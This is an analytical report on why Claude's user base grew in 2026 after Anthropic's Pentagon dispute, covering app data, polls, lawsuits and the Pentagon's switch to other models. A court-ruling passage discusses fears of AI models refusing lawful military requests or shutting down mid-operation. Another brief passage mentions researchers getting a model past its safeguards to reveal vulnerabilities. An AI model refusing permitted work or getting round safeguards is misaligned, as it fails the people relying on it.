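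Between January and May, ChatGPT lost about a third as many US daily users as Claude gained, so its departing users could account for at most about a third of Claude's growth. Not all of them went to Claude, since Gemini grew by 13% over the same months. Apptopia also found that Claude was attracting interest from Grok's users. Apptopia is probably right that Claude did ChatGPT little damage overall, but "not stealing" is too strong, because a fair number of people must have switched.

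Outside the United States, ChatGPT's growth more than made up for the loss. Sensor Tower's (2026) annual report on AI apps, released on 16 June, put ChatGPT at 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini at 662 million and Claude at 245 million, according to nnewstech's *Sensor Tower 2026 Report* (2026). ChatGPT had passed a billion monthly users within about three months of the boycott. But its share of the worldwide market for AI assistant apps was down to 46.4% in May, the first time Sensor Tower had put it below half, as International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) reports.

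By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February and passed a billion in August. In November, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the number at 1.2 billion. The increase of 300 million since February is larger than any available estimate of Claude's monthly audience.

### The size of Claude's audience by the autumn

The firms are far apart on how many people use Claude in a month.

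| Firm | Month (2026) | Covers | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor Tower | May | Web and apps | 245 million | 1.1 billion |
| Similarweb | August | Apps | 157 million | not given |
| Similarweb | August | Website | 111 million | not given |
| AIWatch | October | Apps | 124 million | 1.547 billion |

The October figures come from 非凡产研's *全球AI App收入榜单来了，Claude用8%的用户收到21%的钱* (2026), a ranking that the Chinese research firm produced with AIWatch, a team that tracks AI products. The ranking covers Apple's App Store and Google Play but not China's Android stores. Sensor Tower's May total includes the website and the October figure doesn't, so the difference between them doesn't necessarily mean that Claude's audience shrank.

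Similarweb's figure of 157 million users in August looks too high. Appfigures estimates that people downloaded Claude about 21 million times between the start of 2025 and the end of February 2026. Adding 20 million for each month from March to August, which is more than its estimates for June, July or August, brings the total to about 140 million. Similarweb's figure would therefore mean that more people used the app in August than had downloaded it since the start of 2025. Someone with a phone and a tablet may count as two users, and the download estimates may be too low. Either way, dividing the users by the downloads would not give a believable retention rate.

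Claude's estimated weekly use in the United States is much lower than its share of daily app users suggests. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, against 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Gemini. ChatGPT's figure is between five and six times Claude's, compared with two times in Apptopia's data for May. The forecast covers the whole year, including the months before Claude's surge, which may explain part of the difference. Claude's users may also open the app on more days of the week, which would raise its daily numbers but not its weekly ones.

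Claude's share of worldwide web visits to AI chatbots rose from 6.0% to 8.9% in the month to 26 May, according to Similarweb data reported by PPC Land. By October it was 11.7%, and 14.8% in the United States, close to Gemini's 16.5%, according to International Business Times. ChatGPT's visits had also started growing again, by hundreds of millions a month between May and October. It still gets more visits than Gemini, Claude and Perplexity combined, according to Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* (2026).

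If ChatGPT's traffic grew and Claude's share rose too, visits to Claude probably increased again after the summer plateau. In 非凡产研's October app data, Claude's downloads also rose 34.2% from September, and its monthly users rose 15.4%, an increase of 16 or 17 million. ChatGPT's monthly users grew by only 4.6%, but that was about 68 million people.

### What the users paid

Claude caught up with ChatGPT much faster in revenue than in downloads. 鞭牛士's *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (2026) relays estimates that AppMagic, another app-analytics firm, gave Benzinga. Claude's apps took in $97.2 million in July, up from $7.5 million in January. The article's headline calls this a year-on-year rise, but it covers only six months. ChatGPT's apps took in $312.2 million in July, 28% more than in January. For every dollar spent in ChatGPT's apps, people spent 3 cents in Claude's in January and 31 cents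 in July.

| July 2026, AppMagic | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile revenue | $97.2 million | $312.2 million |
| Downloads | 16.6 million | 77.8 million |
| Revenue per download | $5.86 | $4.01 |

Claude's downloads fell 3.5% from June to July while its revenue rose 8.8%. Because subscriptions renew every month, this suggests that earlier users were staying and more of them were starting to pay, and it is decent evidence that curiosity alone didn't drive the spring's growth. But the paying group was fairly small. At $20 a month, the price of the standard Pro plan, $97.2 million in monthly revenue equals just under five million subscriptions, or fewer if many people bought the $100 or $200 plans.

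Revenue per download doesn't reliably show which app earns more from its users. Appfigures's April estimates reversed the order, with $5.83 for ChatGPT and $4.06 for Claude. Appfigures warns that a month's revenue and downloads come largely from different people. The two firms' estimates of ChatGPT's downloads also differ widely, with AppMagic reporting 77.8 million in July and Appfigures 53 million in April.

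Revenue estimates depend just as much on whether a firm deducts store fees. Appfigures estimates that people spent $301 million in ChatGPT's apps in April, of which OpenAI kept $211 million after fees. It also estimates that spending in Claude's apps grew quickly in the spring. People spent $156 million in them from January to April, including $76 million in April alone.

In the third quarter ChatGPT passed TikTok to become the highest-earning app in the world, according to Sensor Tower data cited in *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (吳, 2026). Claude rose two places to eighth. In October ChatGPT's apps took in $480 million and Claude's $105 million, by AIWatch's count. Claude's app revenue was therefore nearly 22% of ChatGPT's, while it had 8% as many monthly app users. 非凡产研 cautions against reading this as spending per person, because the figures leave out subscriptions bought on the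 web. They also leave out advertising revenue, which was growing quickly at ChatGPT. Claude had promised not to carry ads.

Little of Anthropic's business runs through the app stores, according to its own accounts. The company filed publicly for a stock market listing on 26 October (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*) and added third-quarter results a week later. According to the research firm Sacra's report *Anthropic* (2026), revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, of which $6.9 billion came from subscriptions, including those for businesses. The rest came from customers who pay by usage, mostly through the programming interface.

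People appear to have spent a little over $600 million in Claude's apps from January to September, based on Appfigures' total for January to April plus about $95 million for each month after that. That is less than a tenth of Anthropic's subscription revenue and about 2% of its total revenue.

More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, and together they accounted for 74% of revenue. The other 26% came from about 40 million smaller customers, who averaged roughly $230 each. That is close to the price of a year of Claude Pro, but the average includes both small companies that spend thousands of dollars and people who paid for a single month.

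## How much of the rise the dispute explains

The Pentagon dispute probably explains most of Claude's jump in the last days of February and the first week of March, but not the whole rise, because Claude was growing before the dispute and kept growing long after news coverage faded. What about the dispute drew people to Claude is less clear. The Philadelphia Inquirer credited Anthropic's "moral stand", while the headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez's story cited a boycott over OpenAI's contract. TBPN Digest attributed the surge to the news cycle. *Will Anthropic Pivot to Consumer?* (Battelle, 2026) noted that the growth had started earlier and gave some of the credit to advertising.

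Academic work has not settled how much of the rise the dispute explains. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes the surge as a sign that Anthropic's "mission-market alignment", the idea that its principles are also good for business, may be real. But Claude could also have reached first place because people installed it out of curiosity.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Timing | Countries | Later use | ChatGPT |
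|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for Anthropic's refusal | Rise starts by 26 February, when Amodei publicly refused | Strongest in the US, whose citizens the surveillance limit protects | Newcomers stay while the cause matters to them | Little direct loss |
| Anger at OpenAI | Rise starts after the deal, late on 27 February | Wherever ChatGPT's users dislike the deal | People avoid ChatGPT but may pick any rival | Many deletions and a lasting loss |
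| Publicity | Rise follows the headlines | Wherever the story is news | Most newcomers leave within weeks | No loss, and perhaps a gain |
| A better or better-advertised product | Growth before the dispute, with jumps after launches and adverts | Widespread, but mainly the US for the Super Bowl advert | Newcomers stay, and some pay | Slow loss, or people use both |

The same person can fit every row. Suppose a teacher first hears of Claude because Trump attacks Anthropic. She installs it on Saturday because OpenAI's deal annoys her, and she still uses it in June because it writes good lesson plans. If any one of these reasons were missing, she might not be using Claude in June. So nobody can divide the rise among the causes in shares that add up to 100%, but we can still ask how much smaller it would have been without the dispute.

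Claude's rise in other countries suggests that politics or publicity mattered more than the product. Claude reached first place in the App Store in Canada, Germany, Norway and a few other countries within days of doing so in the United States. Few Germans probably saw the Super Bowl advertisement, and a gradual improvement in the product would not have led so many people to download it in the same week. Anthropic's limit on surveillance covered only Americans, so it did not protect Germans. Some may still have admired the company's refusal, disliked Trump, or learned of Claude from the news.

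### Before and after OpenAI's deal

By Lee's figures, Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday 27 February. OpenAI announced its deal late that night, so hardly anyone could have installed Claude that day to protest the deal. Claude had already climbed from 22nd or lower to fourth on Apple's chart between Sunday and Thursday. Support for Anthropic or publicity must explain most of these early gains, perhaps helped by Claude's recent product news.

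Downloads slightly more than doubled over Friday and Saturday, but about two-thirds of the increase came on Saturday, after the deal. Digiday's *How Anthropic’s Pentagon refusal is paying off* cites Similarweb estimates that Claude had 185,510 downloads on Sunday 1 March, 69% more than on Saturday.

Anger at OpenAI could explain much of the weekend's increase, but daily figures can't separate it from other causes. Trump's post and Hegseth's announcement came only a few hours before the deal, and many people probably read about all three together on Saturday morning. By Saturday evening Claude's first place was also in the news, and everyone who looked at the chart saw the app.

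ChatGPT's deletions are better evidence of anger, since people who admire Anthropic or are curious about Claude don't need to delete a rival app. Deletions roughly quadrupled on Saturday. The mood on social media also turned against OpenAI, by more than twice as much as it turned towards Anthropic, at least among people who post about AI companies. Pulsar, a firm that analyses online conversation, scores the positivity of each company's coverage out of 100. After the deal, Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3, according to Digiday.

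Some of that anger predated the deal. A comment under *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting ChatGPT*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, says that more than 1.2 million people had joined the QuitGPT boycott. The comment seems to date from before the Friday deadline. If so, nearly half of the 2.5 million supporters the campaign claimed in March had joined before OpenAI made its Pentagon deal. The campaign also claimed that 1.5 million people had cancelled paid subscriptions, according to MediaPost. That would be 3% of ChatGPT's subscribers, but only OpenAI could verify the claim.

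The anger at OpenAI in March doesn't seem to have lasted among young adults, the group QuitGPT most hoped to win. In YouGov data reported by Search Engine Journal (2026), the share of Generation Z Americans who would consider Claude rose from 14.2% to 28.1% in the second quarter of 2026. The share who would consider OpenAI grew slightly faster proportionally, from 10.1% to 22.1%.

### Public opinion on the dispute

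Three polls asked Americans about the dispute within about two weeks of the break. Morning Consult ran one for ITIF, a technology policy think tank, which published it as *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). It ran another for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that campaigns for AI safeguards, with results in *ARI MC AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026). The polling company Change Research surveyed registered voters for its *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

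| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 25 February, 1,976 adults | May AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance, or must they give the military full access? | Restrict 53%, full access 29% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 6–8 March, 2,200 adults | What should the government do if an AI company refuses domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons? | Negotiate 41%, require the uses 12%, ban the company 16%, not sure 31% |
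| Change Research | 8–12 March, 1,541 registered voters | Do you side with Anthropic, which limits military uses to prevent misuse, or with Hegseth, who says firms must support defence without conditions? | Anthropic 47%, Hegseth 31%, not sure 21% |

The questions are paraphrased here, and their wording matters. The March poll by Morning Consult did not offer the option of leaving Anthropic alone and buying from another company, which critics such as Dean Ball had recommended. The group that sponsored the poll was also involved in the dispute. Its president had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate Anthropic's designation, according to *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026).

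All three polls found more support for Anthropic's position than for the Pentagon's, but the support was weaker than some coverage suggested. Fast Company wrote that more than half of Americans thought the government had gone too far. It seems to have been describing ITIF's poll, in which 47% of all adults, and 50% of those aware of the dispute, described penalising Anthropic as overreach. That poll also came two days before the government carried out its threat.

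Change Research found that Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4% and independents by 60% to 17%, while Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. If support for the refusal drove the downloads, Democrats should have installed Claude far more often than Republicans did. Download figures by party or county would help test this, but no app-analytics firm seems to have published any.

A small share of the public can raise an app's chart ranking, so majority opinion matters less here. On 25 February only 12% of adults had heard "a lot" about the dispute, but that is still more than 30 million people. Appfigures' totals imply roughly 680,000 US downloads of Claude in the first four or five days of March, and about one in fifty of those 30 million people could have produced all of them. The polls show that enough sympathetic people existed, but not that they were the ones installing the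 app.

### What users say about Claude

No one seems to have published a survey of why people installed Claude that weekend. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of AI users in general.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 11 of 14 people who had switched to Claude as their main chatbot came from ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of a boycott because the sample is tiny and ChatGPT had by far the most users. Most switchers to any rival would come from ChatGPT even in an ordinary month.

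*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a much larger survey, of 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June. Claude was the main assistant for 7% of them but accounted for 33% of coding tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39%. Its main users rated fit with their needs as a stronger reason for their choice than any other platform's users did, and habit as a weaker one. They were also the youngest, most male and best-paid group. In Change Research's poll, 48% of female voters and 36% of male voters said that a company should decide how the military may use its technology. So the people who relied most on Claude in June look more like programmers than like the people most sympathetic to Anthropic's position.

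Zou also asked whom people trust, and the answers fit poorly with the idea that the refusal improved Claude's reputation among the wider public. Three months after the favourable publicity, 41% of those who knew of Claude but did not use it ranked it among their three most trusted platforms, compared with 54% for ChatGPT and 60% for Gemini among their own non-users. Among people who did use Claude, the figure was 76%. The dispute may have won trust among people who had become users by June and so were no longer in the non-user group. Zou's survey doesn't show whether use creates trust or people who already trust a product choose to use it.

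The people in Zou's sample probably use AI more than most people do. They came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and 34% of them had used Claude in the past month. An early April survey by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos found that only 4.3% of US adults had used Claude in the past week. The questions and dates differ, but not by enough to explain an eightfold gap. Zou weighted the sample by age and education, but that won't correct for a panel of unusually keen users.

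YouGov's *U.S. AI brand rankings 2026* (2026) best shows how preferences changed over time. It asked American users of generative AI which tool they liked most. Between February and July, ChatGPT lost 5.9 percentage points, Gemini gained 6.8 and Claude gained only 0.8. If anger had driven people from ChatGPT to Claude permanently, Claude's gain should have been much larger. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, also stresses the growing number of people who choose Gemini. Many of Claude's new users apparently adopted it as a second chatbot and still preferred another.

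### Growth without the dispute

Visits to Claude's website were rising quickly before people outside the defence world had heard of the red lines. Battelle cites estimates that monthly visits rose from 16 million in January 2025 to 176 million in December, or about 24% a month. They rose another 15% in January 2026, to 203 million, and reached 824 million by April.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much visits would have grown without the dispute. Growth of 15% a month from January would have brought them to about 309 million in April, and 24% a month to about 391 million, so the existing trend would explain between a sixth and a third of the increase. A more generous estimate assumes that visits kept growing in March and April at February's rate of 43%, which includes the Super Bowl advertisement and the last days before the break. Visits would then have reached 594 million in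 April, and the trend would explain 63% of the increase.

The dispute and everything else that happened in March and April therefore account for somewhere between about 40% and 80% of the website's growth by April. The dispute's share is more likely to lie in the upper half of that range, because growth of 43% for three months running would have been remarkable without some new push. But the calculation overstates the dispute's share by including any effect of Claude's free memory feature, its import tool and other improvements.

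The app's downloads were nearly flat through most of 2025, so it had much less of a trend to continue. Appfigures estimates that nearly a quarter of the increase in daily downloads between mid-January and April had happened by 20 February, a week before the break. Most of that early increase came after the advertising campaign began. The dispute could therefore explain at most about three-quarters of the whole increase, unless the extra downloads from the campaign would have faded by April.

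Card payments also rose early. Indagari, a firm that analyses the card transactions of about 28 million American consumers, found that people began paying for Claude in record numbers between January and February. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions*, a record number of former users also came back in February. News coverage may have reminded them of Claude, or they may have heard that it had improved. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026) dates the steepest rise in new subscribers to late January through February, which began before the Super Bowl campaign and ended just as the boycott took off.

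The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that the number of paying consumers in Indagari's data was about 75% higher in June than in January. AppMagic estimates that revenue inside Claude's phone apps rose thirteenfold from January to July. The figures probably differ because subscriptions bought through Apple appear on card statements under Apple's name, so Indagari would miss them. If so, the card data mostly covers people who subscribed on the website and understates growth among those who came through the App Store.

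Growth after the headlines faded is the best evidence that the product itself contributed to the rise. Epoch AI and Ipsos surveyed three separate samples of US adults and found weekly use of Claude at 3.0% on 3–5 March, 4.4% on 13–15 March and 4.3% on 3–5 April. Use therefore held up into April, but only 50 to 90 people in each sample used Claude, and the upward trend is not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of AI services in the survey. Epoch AI also had no survey from before the break. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) found that 6% of adults had used Claude by 17–23 February, before the break, but it asked whether people had ever used Claude, so the two surveys don't make a before-and-after comparison.

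Other evidence suggests that the product itself contributed to the rise. Businesses rarely choose software to make a political point, and Anthropic's share of organisations that pay for generative AI rose from 29% to 56% in the year to March 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited by Digiday. Among people studying on their own on the training site DataCamp, demand for Claude courses was three times that for ChatGPT courses. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT*, from August, gives Claude a net satisfaction score of 56.2 among current and former users, against 46.5 for Gemini.

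A good product can explain why the number of Claude users didn't collapse after the surge, but not why so many people tried it on the same weekend. The simplest explanation for both is that the dispute brought people to Claude months earlier than they would otherwise have come, along with some who would never have come, and that enough of them liked it to stay.

Some new users may have come because they misunderstood the dispute. Anthropic's red lines had nothing to do with the privacy of customers' conversations, but Battelle summed up Claude's new appeal to consumers as a promise that "your data won't be used by the government".

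### The export-control clash of June 2026

On Friday 12 June Anthropic said it was taking its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) relays reports that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities and taken the finding to the White House. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor. Hegseth said events had proved him right to throw the company out of the Pentagon.

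The Trump administration was again publicly punishing Anthropic. If publicity or sympathy for a target of the administration were enough to raise Claude's downloads, they should have jumped a second time. No firm seems to have published daily figures for that week, but the monthly figures make a big jump unlikely. AppMagic's estimates imply about 17.2 million downloads in June and 16.6 million in July, a difference of about 38,000 a day. If that whole difference came from a burst in mid-June, the burst added about 1.1 million downloads worldwide. Claude gained that many extra downloads in a day and a half in early March, when it was getting about a million a day. Visits to Claude's website also barely changed between May and August.

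Publicity of this kind was evidently not enough to produce a second surge in June, but several differences between June and February weaken the comparison. Anthropic had just withdrawn its best models, which gave newcomers less reason to try Claude. Many of the people inclined to support the company already had the app. The story was also more technical, about export rules and ways around a model's safeguards. In February Anthropic had refused something that most people could understand and many disliked, and a well-known rival had accepted the contract within hours. Neither happened in June. The lack of a second surge therefore fits the view that principle and anger at OpenAI both mattered in February, but it doesn't show which mattered more.

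### Earlier boycotts and buycotts

MediaPost's columnist cancelled a ChatGPT subscription but argues that consumer boycotts seldom work, even when people understand the product and have an alternative, and that most AI users do neither. That last claim is too pessimistic, since Claude and Gemini were both free to try. Three earlier cases better show what usually follows.

The closest parallel is the #DeleteUber campaign. In January 2017, taxi drivers in New York stopped serving Kennedy airport in protest at Trump's travel ban, and Uber announced that it had turned off its higher peak prices there. Many people took this as an attempt to profit from the strike. They posted pictures of themselves deleting the app, and Lyft, a smaller rival that had pledged $1 million to the American Civil Liberties Union, passed Uber in the App Store for the first time. In the prospectus for its 2019 stock market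 listing, Uber wrote that hundreds of thousands of consumers had stopped using its platform within days.

Uber reported these losses itself, whereas OpenAI has never said how many customers ChatGPT lost. Uber's experience suggests that a campaign of this kind can drive many customers away from a dominant app without threatening its position, since Uber had 91 million monthly users by the end of 2018. Lyft's long-run gain from the campaign can't be isolated, because Uber went through several more scandals in 2017, including complaints of sexual harassment that helped force out its chief executive. Claude also has an advantage that Lyft lacked, since riders who move to a smaller service may wait longer for a car, while a chatbot doesn't get worse when fewer people use it.

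In January 2021 WhatsApp told its users to accept a new privacy policy, and many wrongly concluded that its owner, Facebook, would be able to read their messages. Elon Musk told his followers to use Signal, a rival run by a non-profit. Sensor Tower estimated that people installed Signal about 7.5 million times between 6 and 10 January, more than 40 times as often as in the week before. WhatsApp postponed the policy by three months, and by 2025 it had more than three billion monthly users.

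Signal's surge shows that huge numbers of people can rush to a challenger while the market leader keeps growing, as ChatGPT's worldwide audience also did. But it is a poor guide to how many newcomers stay, because people who move to Signal can use it to talk only to friends who have moved too. Most people kept WhatsApp for that reason, whereas people can use Claude even if none of their friends do.

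Goya, an American maker of Latin American food, is the only one of the three cases with a careful academic study of sales. After its chief executive praised Trump at the White House in July 2020, opponents called for a boycott and supporters urged people to buy more. Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu used household purchase records to measure the effect on sales in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (2023). Goya's sales rose 22%, because the extra buying outweighed the boycott, but the increase disappeared within three weeks. In heavily Republican counties, sales rose by more than half. They found no matching fall in heavily Democratic counties or among Goya's core Latino customers.

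Claude's US audience kept growing through March and April. If its use had followed Goya's pattern, it would have fallen back to its February level before the end of March. Political support alone therefore probably doesn't explain Claude's later growth. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Goya's supporters had to pay for each additional purchase, while people who installed Claude to support Anthropic had a free app that they could find a use for weeks later.

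The Goya study separated the buycott from the boycott by comparing Republican and Democratic counties before and after the chief executive's remarks. Because Change Research found voters so divided over Anthropic, the same comparison should work for Claude and ChatGPT, using the phone panels that the analytics firms already have.

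## What the episode changed for the Pentagon, the courts and the two companies (March to December 2026)

On 9 March, the day ChatGPT regained first place on Apple's US chart, Anthropic filed two lawsuits against the Pentagon, one in San Francisco and one in Washington. By the end of September, Anthropic had won the San Francisco case and lost the Washington one, and the Pentagon had almost finished replacing Claude with rival models. Claude's popularity with consumers had little visible effect on the lawsuits or the replacement.

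### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic needed two cases because Hegseth had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, is a defence procurement law that Congress wrote with saboteurs in mind, and Anthropic could challenge that designation in a federal trial court. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of a 2018 act on supply chain security, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, hears challenges under that act. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the judges' account of how Hegseth used the second law.

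Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, accused Anthropic of shopping for a friendly court in California. He called the D.C. Circuit "more of a national security-oriented forum", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). But Anthropic is headquartered in San Francisco, which is a sufficient reason to sue there.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
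|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Other measures at issue | Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors | None |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the measures | 8 April: judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: measures unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

### Judge Lin and the First Amendment

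The San Francisco case went to Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. On 26 March, she issued a preliminary injunction restoring the legal position of the morning of 27 February, before Trump and Hegseth published their posts. The Pentagon did not have to use Claude under the injunction and could still move to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed a week later but did not ask for an emergency suspension. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

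Lin's final ruling in August rests mainly on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A company that claims retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

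Government lawyers argued that turning down a contract term isn't speech, and that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin replied that a contract negotiation can raise matters of great public concern, and that Amodei had debated such matters openly. She relied heavily on the government's own words as evidence of motive, including Hegseth's complaint about "arrogance" and Michael's about Anthropic's hostility in the press. The Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for about two years, and the record contains no mention of a supply chain risk until after the dispute became public. She concluded that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic".

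The timing weakens this reasoning. Hegseth first threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied it to the contract terms, which suggests he was punishing the refusal and not the publicity. Lin points out that the press had been covering the dispute since January. She also cites the Pentagon's fear, described in a government filing, that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. If the Pentagon did fear this, signing the contract would not have removed the supposed danger, and the refusal can't fully explain the penalty.

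An email from Michael also damaged the government's case by making it hard to believe that he considered Anthropic a saboteur. On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Lin also ruled for Anthropic because the government had penalised the company without giving it a chance to respond, and because Hegseth had no authority under the statute to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with it. The Pentagon conceded procedural errors. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps.

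The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, objected the next day. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin's ruling allowed, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in unrelated work.

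### The D.C. Circuit's decision

In its *Order* (2026) of 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it heard the case, but agreed to hear the case quickly. The United States was by then at war with Iran. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of a court managing the military's AI supply during a war.

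Those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic included 149 former judges, a group of Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. But at the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box".

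Katsas wrote the 25 September decision upholding the designation by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. It also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

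Suppose a company sells the Army an autopilot and states in the contract that it will not fly below 100 metres. Under the majority's reasoning, the Army could treat the autopilot as a supply chain risk, because a mission might fail if a pilot needed to fly lower. Under Henderson's reasoning, the law is for suppliers that hide such a limit or add it secretly, so the Army, which knows about this one, should buy a different autopilot.

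Lin found that Anthropic has no access to Claude after installation, but the majority's fear does not depend on such access, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a request. That is true of every major chatbot, however, and government lawyers had conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. OpenAI's contract even provides for filters run by OpenAI. Anthropic differed in having an unresolved argument over terms, so the ruling gives the Pentagon strong leverage over any supplier that holds out in a negotiation.

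The two rulings can stand together because they concern different laws. ABC News reported that Lin's ruling was still in effect after the Washington decision. A contractor could therefore be barred from building Claude into a sensitive military system while its accountants could still use it for unrelated work, which Hegseth's original post would also have forbidden.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A trade association had already expressed concern on the day of the ruling (Jones, 2026, *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*). Seventeen former officials from both parties then warned that the decision would "threaten all defense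 contractors", Vincent reported on 21 October.

The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and appeals courts turn down most requests of this kind.

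### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon was using Claude in a war when it blacklisted Anthropic. The Next Web (2026) reported on 6 March that Claude was one of the main tools in Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that American forces in the Middle East used to manage data for their operations. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered all departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by 1 September.

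In mid-March, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving operations in Iran from Claude to other models (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). By 10 September, about 90% of the classified work had been transferred, according to Michael, who said Maven had switched months earlier.

The Pentagon missed its deadline for dropping Anthropic's products by about a month. On 5 October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using them. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's story, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, then told CBS that the change had not hampered operations, according to *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026).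 There have been no reports since of the Pentagon using Claude again.

Sankar had an interest in reassuring his customer, and Michael in making the switch look like a success. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. This may be true, but the comparison is unfair if they were remembering an older Claude model. A Claude model on a military system doesn't improve after installation, and the Pentagon had little reason to install new ones after February.

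One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the military's GenAI.mil platform, which couldn't run AI agents or connect to an inbox, so the difference had more to do with the platform than with the models on it.

Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading company changes every month or so. The Pentagon now buys from several suppliers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. That makes good sense for the military, and it also means the next company to insist on limits will be easier to replace than Anthropic was.

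The break was less complete elsewhere in the government. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that it offered to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials on 17 April, in talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". The National Security Agency and NASA started using Mythos around then, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, but it is unclear whether the October announcement covered its use of Mythos.

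### Business customers and investors

The designation worried some companies well outside the defence industry. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Defence start-ups also reacted quickly. Capital Brief quotes Harstrick, an investor in such firms, as saying that most were "very strict" in interpreting the rules because they depended on large military contracts.

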